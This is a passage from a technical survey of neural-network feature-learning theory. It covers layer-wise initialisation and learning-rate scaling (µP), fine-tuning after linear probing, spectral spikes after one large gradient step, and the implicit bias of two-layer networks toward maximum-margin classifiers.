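So far both layers have started at the same scale. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, vary the scales separately. They begin with a single linear hidden unit, whose prediction is b·x with b = aw. If the output weight has learning rate η_a and the hidden weights η_w, the conserved difference from the previous section becomes

δ = η_w a² − η_a|w|²

An initialisation is upstream if δ is positive, which makes the hidden weights learn faster, and downstream if δ is negative. Raising η_w has the same effect on δ as increasing the output weight.

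Under gradient flow b changes at the rate

db/dt = (η_w a² I + η_a wwᵀ) Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ

where I is the identity matrix. The table gives the resulting speeds along b and perpendicular to it when |b| = 1 and both learning rates are 1.

| δ | Speed along b | Speed perpendicular to b |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (upstream) | 10.2 | 10.1 |
| 0 (balanced) | 2 | 1 |
| −10 (downstream) | 10.2 | 0.1 |

With the upstream start, b moves almost equally fast in every direction, as it would in ordinary linear regression, and the kernel hardly changes. With the downstream start, b quickly reaches the best length for its current direction but turns very slowly. Training is therefore lazy at first and, if the starting direction was wrong, the unit learns features late. A linear unit learns features quickly only from the balanced start.

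ReLU units respond differently because the direction of wⱼ determines which inputs activate unit j. This direction turns at a rate proportional to η_w aⱼ/|wⱼ|. Multiplying the output weights by 10 and dividing the hidden weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, but the hidden weights turn 100 times faster. A small change in these weights can then switch units on or off for many inputs, and each switch changes the tangent kernel. The imbalance that makes a linear network lazy can therefore speed up feature learning in a ReLU network. Xu and Ziyin recommend balancing the layers to achieve feature learning, but their argument comes from the linear case.

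Kunin and colleagues trained wide ReLU networks to imitate a narrow one with 100 input dimensions. Test loss was lowest, and the kernel changed most, with an upstream initialisation and a small overall scale. In that setting, the units' activation patterns changed a great deal while the weights moved little. With a downstream initialisation at the same small scale, the weights had to move much further.

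The effect also appeared in practical networks when Kunin and colleagues shrank the first layer's starting weights. The first-layer filters of image classifiers resembled edge detectors more closely, and networks needed fewer examples to learn a synthetic hierarchical task. A one-layer transformer learning modular arithmetic generalised sooner, even though the researchers rescaled less than 6% of its weights. But the theory covers gradient flow in two-layer ReLU networks, and minibatches and finite steps break its conservation law.

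### Why width makes updates larger

In a deep network, a single learning rate can be too high for the output layer and too low for the hidden layers. This is because the inner product of two lists of m numbers of order 1 has size about √m if the lists are unrelated and about m if they are correlated. For m = 10,000, the size is about 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

Before training, the weights are independent of the data, so the smaller figure applies. A gradient step changes this because it adds a multiple of the current activations to the weights. For the output layer, the step is ηrφ(x), which changes the prediction for the same input by ηr|φ(x)|², an amount of order ηm.

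Standard scaling gives each weight a starting variance of about one over the number of inputs to its unit, and all layers one learning rate. The output weights then have size 1/√m, so the gradient that reaches each hidden unit is of order 1/√m. An update to a matrix between two hidden layers changes the input to each unit by about η × (1/√m) × m = η√m. For m = 10,000, the orders of magnitude are:

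| Learning rate | Change in a hidden unit's input | Change in the network's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1/m | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1/√m | 1 | 100 |

As the network widens, feature learning vanishes at the lower learning rate, while at the higher rate the features change but the output grows without limit. Everett, Xiao and colleagues point out that small-scale experiments may not reveal this mismatch, because it outweighs other effects only beyond a certain width (*Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, 2024).

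### What the maximal-update parameterisation fixes

Separate learning rates for each layer solve only part of the problem. As in the previous section, the sign of each output weight sets the direction in which its feature moves. Once each feature has changed by order 1, multiplying these changes by the starting output weights gives m terms of size 1/√m that mostly share a sign, so their sum is of order √m.

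Yang and Hu proposed the maximal-update parameterisation, or µP, to control both effects. It makes the starting output weights √m times smaller, so that their products with the feature changes sum to order 1. It also scales the learning rates so that each layer's update changes that layer's output by order 1. In a two-layer network, µP is equivalent to γ = 1/m with a learning rate proportional to m. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends Yang and Hu's division into two regimes to adaptive optimisers such as Adam. In the regime without feature learning, pretraining still brings no benefit.

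Training under µP looks similar at different widths, so one can tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, study this similarity through the singular values of the hidden weights. During training, some singular values, called spikes, separate from the bulk of those of the random starting matrix. In deep linear networks, when the spikes emerged and grew depended much less on width under µP than under the scaling that leads to the kernel regime. The leading eigenvalue of the tangent kernel also grew at a similar pace across widths under µP. This helps explain why learning rates carry over, because that eigenvalue limits the stable step size.

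The spikes in residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly at widths 256 and 2,048. For tasks with many outputs, such as ImageNet classification and language modelling, Lauditi and colleagues found that training reshaped the whole bulk instead of adding a few spikes.

### A dispute over alignment exponents

The case for µP assumes that the initial output weights become strongly correlated with the changes in the features, which Everett and colleagues questioned. They describe the correlation between a layer's weights and its incoming activations by an exponent, which is 0.5 if the two are unrelated and 1 if fully aligned. In language models of width 4,096 with 1.9 billion parameters, trained with Adam, the output layer's exponent started at 0.5. It peaked above 0.9 under µP but only between 0.7 and 0.8 under standard scaling. At this width, an exponent of 0.75 multiplies the output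 by 512, compared with 64 for no alignment and 4,096 for full alignment.

Everett and colleagues concluded that the existing theory may be too restrictive. Standard starting weights also allow feature learning at infinite width if each layer has a suitable learning rate and the starting output weights do not align with the feature changes. Their best recipe for Adam kept the learning rate of the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector, constant as the width m grew, and made the hidden and output layers' rates proportional to 1/m. This recipe outperformed µP in experiments with models of up to 26.8 billion parameters.

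Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, object that this exponent mixes several effects because it compares the total weights with the total activations. They separately measured how weight updates correlate with incoming activations and how starting weights correlate with changes in activations. Both correlations tended to weaken during training, but they depended little on width, even after about 2,000 batches. This is the more direct test because the theory relies on how the correlations vary with width. It implies that the output does grow with width under Everett and colleagues' recipe, and that the recipe must succeed for some other reason.

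### Why the loss function matters

Haas and colleagues trace this to the loss. With the squared loss, an output that is far too large produces an equally large residual, which makes the next update even larger. With the logistic loss or its multiclass version, cross-entropy, the update depends instead on the difference between the target and a predicted probability, which never exceeds 1 in size, however large the output becomes.

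The hidden layers then set the limit on the learning rate. For deep fully connected networks with standard scaling and plain stochastic gradient descent, Haas and colleagues prove that

- up to order 1/m, training is stable under both losses, but the features stop changing as the width grows;
- between 1/m and 1/√m, the squared loss diverges, while under cross-entropy the output grows with width but the loss, gradients and activations stay bounded;
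- above 1/√m, training is unstable under both losses.

When the learning rate scales as 1/√m, where m is the width, the hidden layers change by an amount that does not depend on width. Very wide networks with standard scaling can therefore learn features, contrary to the earlier prediction, which assumed that the output stays bounded.

Experiments with image classifiers up to 16,384 units wide supported the predicted limits. Quadrupling the width roughly halved the largest stable learning rate under cross-entropy and quartered it under the squared loss. The best learning rate was usually close to the largest stable one. Language models trained with stochastic gradient descent also followed the 1/√m rule. With Adam, the best rate fell roughly as 1/√m if the normalisation layers had trainable parameters, and closer to 1/m if they did not.

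The theory also explains part of the advantage of cross-entropy over the squared loss. Under µP the output stays bounded with either loss, so the choice of loss should matter less. In eight-layer networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the gap in training accuracy between the two losses was smaller under µP than under standard scaling.

Even with large learning rates, standard scaling differs from µP. The input layer's contribution to feature learning still vanishes as width grows, and very large outputs push predicted probabilities close to 0 or 1, which Haas and colleagues suggest may contribute to overconfidence. They also found that, on image data, the best learning rate under Everett and colleagues' recipe fell as width grew, so a rate tuned on a small network would be too high for a large one. They still recommend µP's learning rates.

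### Fitting the output layer before fine-tuning

Pretrained networks start with useful features, so changing them can do harm. Fine-tuning adapts such a network to a new task, usually by replacing the output layer with a random or zero one and then training all the layers. The new output layer leaves a large residual, which also changes the features once the output weights are nonzero.

For example, suppose a pretrained linear network has the single feature w·x with w = (1, 1), and the new target is x₁ + x₂, so an output weight of a = 1 is correct for every input. The only training example is x = (1, 0), with target 1. Training the output weight alone finds a = 1. Training both layers from a = 0 keeps w₁² − a² equal to 1 and never changes w₂, because the training input is zero in that coordinate. Training ends at w₁ = 1.27 and a = 0.79, so the network fits its training example exactly but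 predicts 0.79 instead of 1 for the input (0, 1). Starting from a = 2, it would predict 1.82.

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. They assume, as in the example, that the training inputs do not cover some directions. Even with perfect pretrained features, fine-tuning from a random output layer then gives a positive error on inputs from those directions at every moment of training, so early stopping cannot remove the error.

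Their remedy is to fit the output layer first, as a linear probe, and then fine-tune the whole network. If the features are perfect, the probe leaves no residual, so fine-tuning changes nothing. The exact solution at the start of this section behaves the same way, since Θ can change only if the prediction p does. Kumar and colleagues have no such guarantee for imperfect features.

They compared the methods on image tasks with ten shifts between training and test data, such as from sketches to photographs. The table gives average accuracy.

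| Method | Same distribution | Shifted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune all layers | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train the output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Train the output layer, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose the stopping time and learning rate, fine-tuning reached only 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for training the output layer alone. Ordinary fine-tuning outperformed output-layer training on the test sets CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which were designed to resemble the training data closely.

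Measurements of the features support part of the explanation. On a task with 17 animal classes, ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of familiar inputs by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted inputs by 0.0167. Fitting the output layer first reduced these distances to 0.0011 and 0.0009, a large drop, as the theory predicts. But ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of familiar inputs only about 13% farther than those of shifted inputs, a much smaller difference than in the linear model, where features in unseen directions do not move at all.

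The success of fitting the output layer before fine-tuning depends on how well the pretrained features suit the new task. On satellite images from the training region, this method gave 51.8% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for ordinary fine-tuning and 49.1% for training the output layer alone. Medical images can pose a similar difficulty. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), training only the output layer gave the lowest validation score of all the strategies compared, an area under the ROC curve of 59.5%, where chance is 50%. An output layer that fits this poorly leaves a large residual, so it would do little to limit changes to the features during later fine-tuning.

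## One large gradient step, then a refitted output layer

When both layers train together, exact solutions are mostly limited to linear networks, but a simpler procedure gives exact results for nonlinear networks too. It draws the hidden weights at random, takes one gradient step on them while the output weights stay frozen, then refits the output weights by ridge regression on fresh examples.

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, worked out what the single step adds to otherwise random features. Their inputs are standard normal, and the target y = g(w*·x) + noise depends on one unknown direction, the unit vector w*. The number of examples n, the input dimension d and the number of hidden units m grow in proportion. They fit the output layer on fresh examples to keep the problem tractable, because the updated hidden weights already depend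 on the first batch and its noise. They compare this split to pretraining features on one dataset and fitting an output layer on another. Their results do not cover ordinary training, which reuses its examples.

### Why the first gradient is nearly rank one

Let f(x) = a·φ(x)/√m, with output weights of size about 1/√m and hidden weight vectors of length about 1. The starting predictions are then of order 1/√m, so the residuals almost equal the targets. In Ba and colleagues' scaling of the step size η, unit j moves by approximately

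Δwⱼ = ηaⱼ × (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) xᵢ

The slope σ′ differs between units and examples. Replacing it by its average μ₁ gives

ΔW ≈ ημ₁aĉᵀ, where ĉ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

Every unit moves along the same input direction, the measured correlation between inputs and labels, by an amount proportional to its output weight.

The fluctuations in the slope can be neglected because they point in many unrelated directions, even though they are not small for any single unit and example. The largest singular value of an n × m matrix of ones is √(nm), whereas that of a matrix with independent random entries of mean 0 and variance 1 is not much above √n + √m. For n = m = 10,000, these are 10,000 and 200. Ba and colleagues prove that the largest singular value of the remainder is smaller than that of the whole gradient by a factor of order log²n/√n.

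The direction ĉ only estimates w*. For a noiseless linear target, the cosine between them is about 1/√(1 + d/n), which is 0.71 with n = d examples and 0.95 with n = 10d.

The updated W is a random matrix plus a spike of strength θ = ημ₁|a||ĉ|. The spike shows up in the spectrum only if θ exceeds a threshold, known as the BBP transition after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. For a square matrix (m = d), the largest singular value is θ + 1/θ if θ exceeds 1, and otherwise stays at 2, the edge of the random bulk. The table uses m = d = 10,000.

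| Spike strength θ | Largest singular value of W | Cosine of its direction with ĉ | Typical movement of one unit's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | about 0 | 0.005 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.75 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 100.01 | 1.00 | 1 |

A spike can therefore dominate the spectrum while each unit has hardly moved. Ba and colleagues study two step sizes. With η of order 1, the spike is comparable to the largest singular value of the starting weights. With η of order √m, each unit's weights change by an amount comparable to their starting length, as under µP. (Later papers leave out a factor of √m, so the same two steps appear there as order √d and order d.)

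### One spike in the weights, several in the features

After the step, unit j computes σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼz), where wⱼ is its starting weight vector, bⱼ = ημ₁aⱼ, and z = ĉ·x is the input's component along the learned direction. Expanding in powers of the shift gives

σ(wⱼ·x) + bⱼz σ′(wⱼ·x) + ½(bⱼz)² σ″(wⱼ·x) + …

If we replace each derivative with its average, the kth term adds a rank-one matrix to Φ, with entries proportional to zᵢᵏbⱼᵏ. Its singular value is of order √(nm)(η/√m)ᵏ, while the singular values of Φ's random bulk reach order √n. The kth spike therefore stands out from the bulk once η exceeds about m^((k−1)/2k). For m = 10,000, the linear spike appears at η of about 1, the quadratic at 10, the cubic at 22 and the quartic at 32. The thresholds for all higher k lie below √m = 100.

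In *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023) prove that a step size that grows with the sample size produces a sequence of spikes in the spectrum of the feature matrix, each corresponding to a polynomial feature. In the large-size limit, these spikes determine the training and test errors. The hidden weights gain only one direction, but the activation function turns it into several new features for the output layer to use.

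### What small and large steps can learn

With only order d examples, a model with standard fixed features can learn at most the linear part of the target, because of the degree barrier described earlier. Its error is at least that of the best linear predictor, which equals the power of the target's nonlinear part.

A step with η of order 1 does not remove this limit. Ba and colleagues prove, for odd activation functions, that the updated features give the same test error as linear features μ₁Wx plus independent noise. The step still lowers the error at any fixed ratio of n, d and m, provided both the activation function and the target have a linear part. But the gain vanishes as m/d grows, which suggests the step mainly compensates for having few random features.

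Bhandarkar and Hanin have a similar result for deep linear networks. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, no combination of step strength and ridge penalty outperforms the best-tuned ridge regression without the step. The step can improve on this only if the inputs vary strongly enough along a direction related to the target.

With η of order √m, the shifts bⱼ are of order 1 and the features depend on z nonlinearly. Averaging many units with the same shift b gives the function of z that one obtains by averaging σ(bz + ξ) over standard normal ξ. Let τ be the smallest mean squared difference between g(z) and this average, over all b, with z also standard normal. For a bounded activation function, a suitable ridge and a large enough ratio n/d, Ba and colleagues bound the error of the refitted network by

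10τ + C(√(τd/n) + d/n)

where C is a constant. If σ and g are both the error function erf, b = √3 reproduces the target exactly, so τ = 0 and the error falls in proportion to d/n. Fixed kernels stay above 0.040 on this target, about 9% of its total power. The exact step size does not matter here, because the random output weights give different units different shifts and the new output layer can rely on the useful ones.

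The bound shows an advantage over fixed kernels only if the nonlinear power of the target exceeds 10τ, although the factor of 10 is not the best possible. Ba and colleagues also establish an advantage when σ and g are both tanh. For most other pairs, they expect that learning a good representation takes more than one step, even though the target depends on a single direction.

### Which directions the hidden weights find

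Many targets depend on several directions. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) determines which of these directions the hidden weights learn. This depends on the leap index ℓ, the lowest degree of any non-constant term in the target's Hermite expansion. The index is 1 if the expansion has a linear term and 2 for the target x₁x₂.

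If ℓ = 1, order d examples are enough for one step, but all units move along the same direction c, the average of yx. If ℓ = 2, c is zero and the gradient of unit j is proportional to Qwⱼ, where Q is again the average of yxxᵀ. Units with different starting weights then move in different directions, but a random wⱼ overlaps with any target direction by only about 1/√d, which weakens the signal by the same factor. In general, the signal has ℓ − 1 such factors, so its size is d^(−(ℓ−1)/2), while the sampling noise in the gradient has size √(d/n). The two are equal at n = d^ℓ. For d = 100, ignoring constants, one step needs 100 examples for ℓ = 1, 10,000 for ℓ = 2 and a million for ℓ = 3.

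Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi showed in 2022 that somewhat more than d² examples suffice in the second case. Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues extend this to every ℓ and prove that substantially fewer examples are not enough. When a target has both linear and higher-degree parts, the linear part dominates the gradient step and keeps it from picking up the other directions, even with order d² examples. Estimating the linear part and subtracting it from the labels first lets the step pick up the remaining directions. In simulations with 512 input dimensions, this lowered the error below that of the best quadratic predictor.

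A network can learn much more in several gradient steps than in one, even if each step uses a fresh batch of only order d examples. If the target is x₁ + x₁x₂, the network learns x₁ in the first step. With x₁ fixed, the target is linear in x₂, so the network learns x₂ in the second step. If the target is x₁ + x₂x₃, fixing x₁ leaves the product x₂x₃, which has no linear part, so the network can't learn x₂ or x₃ in any fixed number of these steps.

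Changing one sign in the target can make the same difference. Let u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₁² − x₂² equals √2u + 2uv, so the hidden weights learn u and then v. If the sign before x₂² is plus, the target becomes √2u + u² + v², and the hidden weights do not learn v.

The theorem for several gradient steps assumes polynomial activation functions and targets. The output weights also stay frozen during these steps, so they cannot grow with the features as they do in joint training.

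### What the refitted output layer can use

Suppose the number of hidden units stays fixed as d grows, and the hidden weights align with only some of the target directions. Each unit's weights are almost perpendicular to the remaining target directions. Since the inputs areGaussian, the rest of the unit's input is almost independent of the target, and output weights of moderate size cannot recover the missing part. Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues prove that the error is at least the average variance of the target given the learned directions. For the target x₁ + x₁x₂, one step learns only the x₁ direction, so that variance is x₁², which averages 1, half the target's power.

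In a network with order d units, the units' tiny overlaps with unlearned directions add up. Each unit responds weakly to x₂, but the strength of that response depends on x₁, because x₁ shifts where on its activation function the unit operates. The output layer can therefore combine many units to form x₁x₂ after a single step. It still cannot form x₂x₃, because the features remain effectively linear in the unlearned directions.

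The next table gives the number of steps, each using order d examples, after which the refitted network can learn the target. The second column gives the order of both the width and the sample size that fixed random features need. H₃(x) is x³ − 3x.

| Target | Fixed features | Steps, fixed number of units | Steps, order d units |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ | d² | 2 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂x₃ | d² | never | never |
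| x₁ + x₁x₂ + H₃(x₁)x₃ | d⁴ | 2 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + H₃(x₂)x₃ | d⁴ | 3 | 2 |

The last two targets have degree 4, so fixed features need order d⁴ examples to learn them. Once the hidden weights contain a direction, the degree along that direction no longer sets the power of d in the number of examples needed. The negative results are proven for one step, both for a fixed number of units and for order d units. The claim that a large enough network reaches the lower bound is partly a conjecture, supported by simulations.

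### The discarded output weights leave a trace

In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*, Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024) derive the exact test error for the largest step. Earlier work had only bounds or non-rigorous calculations. The paper uses slightly more than order d examples for the step, so that the spike points along w*, and restricts the initial output weights to a few distinct values. Units with the same initial output weight form a group that receives the same shift, and the problem reduces to a small set of equations for these groups.

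The solution shows that the whole spectrum of the features changes. In one example with ReLU units, the bulk of the feature covariance widened and developed a longer tail. The paper's interpretation is that the many polynomial spikes produced by smaller steps merge with the random bulk as the step grows.

The initial output weights also limit what the new output layer can learn, because they shape the features that remain after the refit discards them. With erf units, averaging over the units that share an initial output weight gives erf(bz/√3), an S-shaped curve. If all output weights start equal, only one such curve is available, and it always rises or always falls. Two different starting values allow curves that both rise and fall. In simulations with 2,048 ReLU units and a tanh target, test error dropped markedly when the output weights started at two or four values instead of one.

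These results assume Gaussian inputs and very large networks, although the predicted errors matched simulations at moderate sizes.

### The step as a stretch of the input space

Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, describe the same change through the kernel. Before the step, each hidden weight vector has variance 1/d in every direction. The step adds variance of order η²/m along w*. They prove that the new feature kernel is close to the original one applied to transformed inputs,

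K₁(x, x′) = K₀(Γ^(1/2)x, Γ^(1/2)x′), where Γ = A·I + B·w*w*ᵀ

A is close to 1 and B is of order η² when m is proportional to d. One gradient step therefore acts like stretching the inputs along the target direction and then using a fixed kernel.

For ReLU units, the function w*·x is an eigenfunction of the kernel, and its eigenvalue rises from about 1/(4d) to (A + B)/(4d). The eigenvalues of linear functions in perpendicular directions change only by the factor A. With η = 10, the eigenvalue for w*·x grows roughly a hundredfold, ignoring constants, so regression needs far fewer examples to learn that function. The kernel's leading eigenfunction, initially proportional to the length of x, also mixes with a quadratic function of w*·x, but only weakly unless η approaches √m.

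In an experiment with 300 input dimensions, the test error of a trained ReLU network approached that of regression with the stretched kernel as the training set grew. This supports using the kernel to describe what training achieves. The kernel is not a substitute for training, however, because it was built using w*, which the network had to learn from data.

### Inputs with structure of their own

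When inputs are spread evenly in all directions, only the labels can single out one direction. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar, 2025) studies inputs with an extra variance of n^(2ν) along one direction q. For smooth activation functions, the gradient then has two main components, one along the correlation between inputs and residuals and one along q.

Below ν = 1/4, the gradient is approximately rank one and usually follows the residuals. Between 1/4 and 1/2, it is approximately rank two. Above 1/2, the component along q dominates. For n = 10,000, these boundaries correspond to extra variances of 100 and 10,000. The component along q can appear even when q is unrelated to the target, so a low-rank gradient alone is not evidence that the network is learning the task.

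The estimated ν was 0.78 for MNIST images, where the gradient mostly followed the data's dominant direction. Adding noise to the inputs weakened the gradient's component along this direction and made the residual component more prominent. For CIFAR-10 features from a pretrained ResNet-18, ν was 0.36 and the residual component was prominent. The residual component was weaker with ReLU units than with smooth activation functions.

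The scale of the output also affects the gradient's direction. If f = a·φ/√m has output weights of order 1, the initial predictions are as large as the targets. The residuals then include the network's random initial function, so the first step partly removes that function instead of fitting the labels. Sonthalia and colleagues found that the gradient here aligns with the residuals and not with y or w*, and argue that Moniri and colleagues predicted the wrong direction for this scaling. The gradient's direction stayed stable during training when the initial outputs were small. It kept changing when they were large, as one would expect if the gradient aligns with the residuals.

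### When outliers appear over longer training

In the first step, the spike is independent of the random starting weights W. Later gradients depend on W, so the new spikes do too, and the simple threshold for θ no longer applies. Lauditi and colleagues derive a condition that includes this dependence. It gives the training time at which the first singular value leaves the bulk, and it matched simulations of a tanh network with three hidden layers. The time needed to solve it grows as the cube of the number of accumulated rank-one updates, so for the CIFAR-10 networks described earlier they measured the spikes instead of predicting them.

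The number of outputs determines whether training can be described by a few spikes beside a stable bulk. With C outputs, the first gradient is a sum of C rank-one terms, each the product of one output's weights and that output's correlation with the inputs. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the first step therefore adds at most about ten directions. In a language model with about 50,000 output tokens and a width of 768, the gradient has far more terms than dimensions, so no part of the bulk stays unchanged.

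This fits the reshaped bulk that Lauditi and colleagues found in language models and on ImageNet. In their ImageNet ResNet-18, the bulk shifted towards smaller values and grew a right tail at about the time the test loss began to fall. Their theory for many outputs covers only one step in a linear network. The spike model is therefore least complete for the networks with the largest output layers.

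### Spectra of trained networks

Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, trained both layers of the same tanh network to convergence on 2,000 examples with different optimisers. The network had 1,000 inputs and 1,500 hidden units. The target was a nonlinear function of one direction plus a small term in |x|².

| Training method | Learning rate | Spectrum after training | Test error |
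|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5 | Bulk unchanged | 0.364 |
| SGD | 0.1 | Bulk unchanged | 0.369 |
| SGD | 22 | Bulk and one spike | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | Heavy tail | 0.211 |
| Linearised network | – | Fixed kernel | 0.319 |

The hidden weights, the feature kernel and the tangent kernel all showed the same three patterns. Only the networks whose spectra changed did better than the linearised network. For SGD, the spike appeared only above a threshold learning rate. Above that threshold, the spike's direction in the hidden weights aligned with the target direction, and the leading eigenvectors of both kernels aligned with the labels. These networks train for many steps on the same examples, so the spike does not depend on the idealised procedure of taking one step and then refitting the output layer on fresh data.

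In a heavy-tailed spectrum, many eigenvalues leave the bulk instead of one or a few. Other researchers had found that heavy tails in large pretrained models are associated with good generalisation, but Wang and colleagues show that they do not guarantee it. A network that started with heavy-tailed random weights still had a heavy tail after training, but its test error was 1.48, worse than predicting the average label. When the target was built from five directions, the leading 100 eigenvectors captured those directions much better after training with Adam than after gradient descent or SGD, so the directions of the tail's eigenvectors matter more than the tail's shape.

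The order was similar for small convolutional networks trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. Gradient descent left the tangent kernel's spectrum unchanged and reached 79% test accuracy. SGD made the spectrum's tail heavier and reached 84%, and Adam made it heavier still and reached 86.4%. Because the optimiser and the spectrum changed together, these runs cannot show that the change in the spectrum caused the higher accuracy.

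A pretrained network has spikes before it is trained on a new task. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT to classify the sentiment of tweets, the leading eigenvalue of its feature kernel first fell and then rose, while the leading eigenvector became more closely aligned with the new labels. Fine-tuning mainly turned an existing spike towards the new task, which the spike's size alone would not have shown.

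## Which solution training selects: the output layer alone or both layers

An overparameterised network can fit its training data exactly in many ways, and the fit it reaches depends on the loss, the optimiser and which layers train. With the squared loss and fixed features, gradient flow from zero converges to the exact fit with the smallest weight norm. The logistic loss has no minimum at finite weights, so the solution is described by the direction the weights approach.

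### Growing weights with a settling direction

Suppose the output weights a already classify every training example correctly. Each doubling of a then lowers the logistic loss on every example, so the weights grow without bound. The predicted classes depend only on the direction of a.

Each example's contribution to the gradient of the output weights is scaled by 1/(1 + exp(yᵢf(xᵢ))), which is close to exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ)) once the example is well fitted. If yᵢf(xᵢ) is 10 for one example and 15 for another, the first example's scaling factor is about 150 times as large. The direction of the output weights therefore comes to depend mainly on the examples nearest the decision boundary.

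The margin is the smallest value of yᵢf(xᵢ) over the training set. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin for a given length of a. This is the maximum-margin classifier, which a support vector machine also computes. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) recount in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* that the convergence is slow, with an error that shrinks as 1/log t.

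For example, take two training examples whose features, multiplied by their labels, are (1, 0) and (0, 2). With the loss exp(−yf), which behaves like the logistic loss for large margins, gradient flow from zero gives a₁ = ln(1 + t) and a₂ = ½ln(1 + 4t).

| Time | a₁ | a₂ | Ratio a₁/a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 2.40 | 1.86 | 1.29 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 4.15 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 7.60 | 1.82 |

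The maximum-margin direction is (2, 1), which gives both examples the same margin, but after a million units of time the ratio of the two weights is still only 1.82. The starting weights also matter less here than with the squared loss. Any part of a(0) perpendicular to the training features stays the same size while the rest of a grows, so its share of the direction tends to zero.

### Two norms for the same functions

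"Largest margin for a given length" means different things depending on which weights train. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, express the difference through two norms, which are measures of a function's size. Write the network as

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ gⱼσ(θⱼ·x)

where each θⱼ is a hidden weight vector of length one and gⱼ is its coefficient. (A constant entry of 1 in x provides the bias.) In the limit of infinite width, the θⱼ cover every direction. Many sets of coefficients can give the same function f.

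- The kernel norm of f is the smallest possible root mean square of the coefficients, √(Σⱼgⱼ²/m).
- The variation norm of f is the smallest possible mean absolute coefficient, Σⱼ|gⱼ|/m.

Suppose f is the response of a single hidden unit. We can write it by giving that unit the coefficient m and all others zero. The mean absolute coefficient is then 1, but the root mean square is √m, or 100 for m = 10,000. A function can have a small variation norm while depending on only a few units, but a small kernel norm requires spreading it over many.

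If only the output layer trains, the coefficients are the output weights up to a constant factor. Soudry and colleagues' result applies directly, so training finds the maximum-margin classifier in the kernel norm.

If both layers train, unit j's coefficient is proportional to aⱼ|wⱼ|. For a given product, aⱼ² + |wⱼ|² is smallest when the two factors are equal in size, and it then equals 2|aⱼ||wⱼ|. The smallest total squared length of all the weights is therefore proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients. A large margin for a given total squared length is the same as a large margin for a given variation norm. (Chizat and Bach's exact definition for ReLU networks can differ from the one above by up to a factor of 2.)

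The dynamics also show why a few units come to dominate. Suppose that |wⱼ| = |aⱼ| and that the residuals push unit j's coefficient upwards with constant strength s. If only the output layer trains, the coefficient grows in proportion to st. If both layers train, each factor speeds up the other's growth and the coefficient grows as exp(2st). For two units with s = 1 and s = 0.8 and equal starting coefficients, the ratio of coefficients at t = 5 is at most 1.25 when only the output layer trains and 7.4 when both layers train.

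### What the two-layer theorem assumes

Chizat and Bach prove that when gradient flow trains both layers, its limit is a classifier with the largest possible margin in the variation norm, even though the problem is not convex and training could in principle stall at a poor solution. Their theorem requires infinite width, starting weights that cover every direction, and a loss with an exponential tail. If all the hidden units started identical, they would stay identical, and the network generally could not reach the maximum margin.

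The theorem also assumes that the direction of the weights and the relative influence of the training examples both converge. Chizat and Bach leave both as open questions. Their main proof needs a differentiable activation function, such as the squared ReLU, and they extend it to the ordinary ReLU only under an additional condition that they call "arguably too strong". The theorem does not specify how wide the network must be or how long it must train.

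Much more is known about training the output layer alone, because that problem is convex. With suitable step sizes, the best margin found after t steps falls short of the maximum by order 1/√t. About 1/ε² random units are typically enough to approximate a function of moderate kernel norm to within ε, even in high dimensions. A function of moderate variation norm may need exponentially many units if the units' directions are fixed in advance, so training has to adjust the hidden weights to find suitable directions.

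### Why the input dimension drops out of the exponent

Suppose that only r of the d input dimensions matter for telling the classes apart. Let Δ be the distance between the two classes after projecting the inputs onto the best r-dimensional subspace, and let R be the greatest length of any input. For the maximum-margin classifier in the variation norm, Chizat and Bach bound the test error by a sum whose main term is, up to a constant that depends on r,

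(1/√n)(R/Δ)^((r+3)/2)

The actual exponent is slightly larger. For the kernel norm, they prove the same bound only with r = d. If R/Δ = 10, r = 2 and d = 15, R/Δ raised to the exponent is about 316 for the variation norm and about a billion for the kernel norm.

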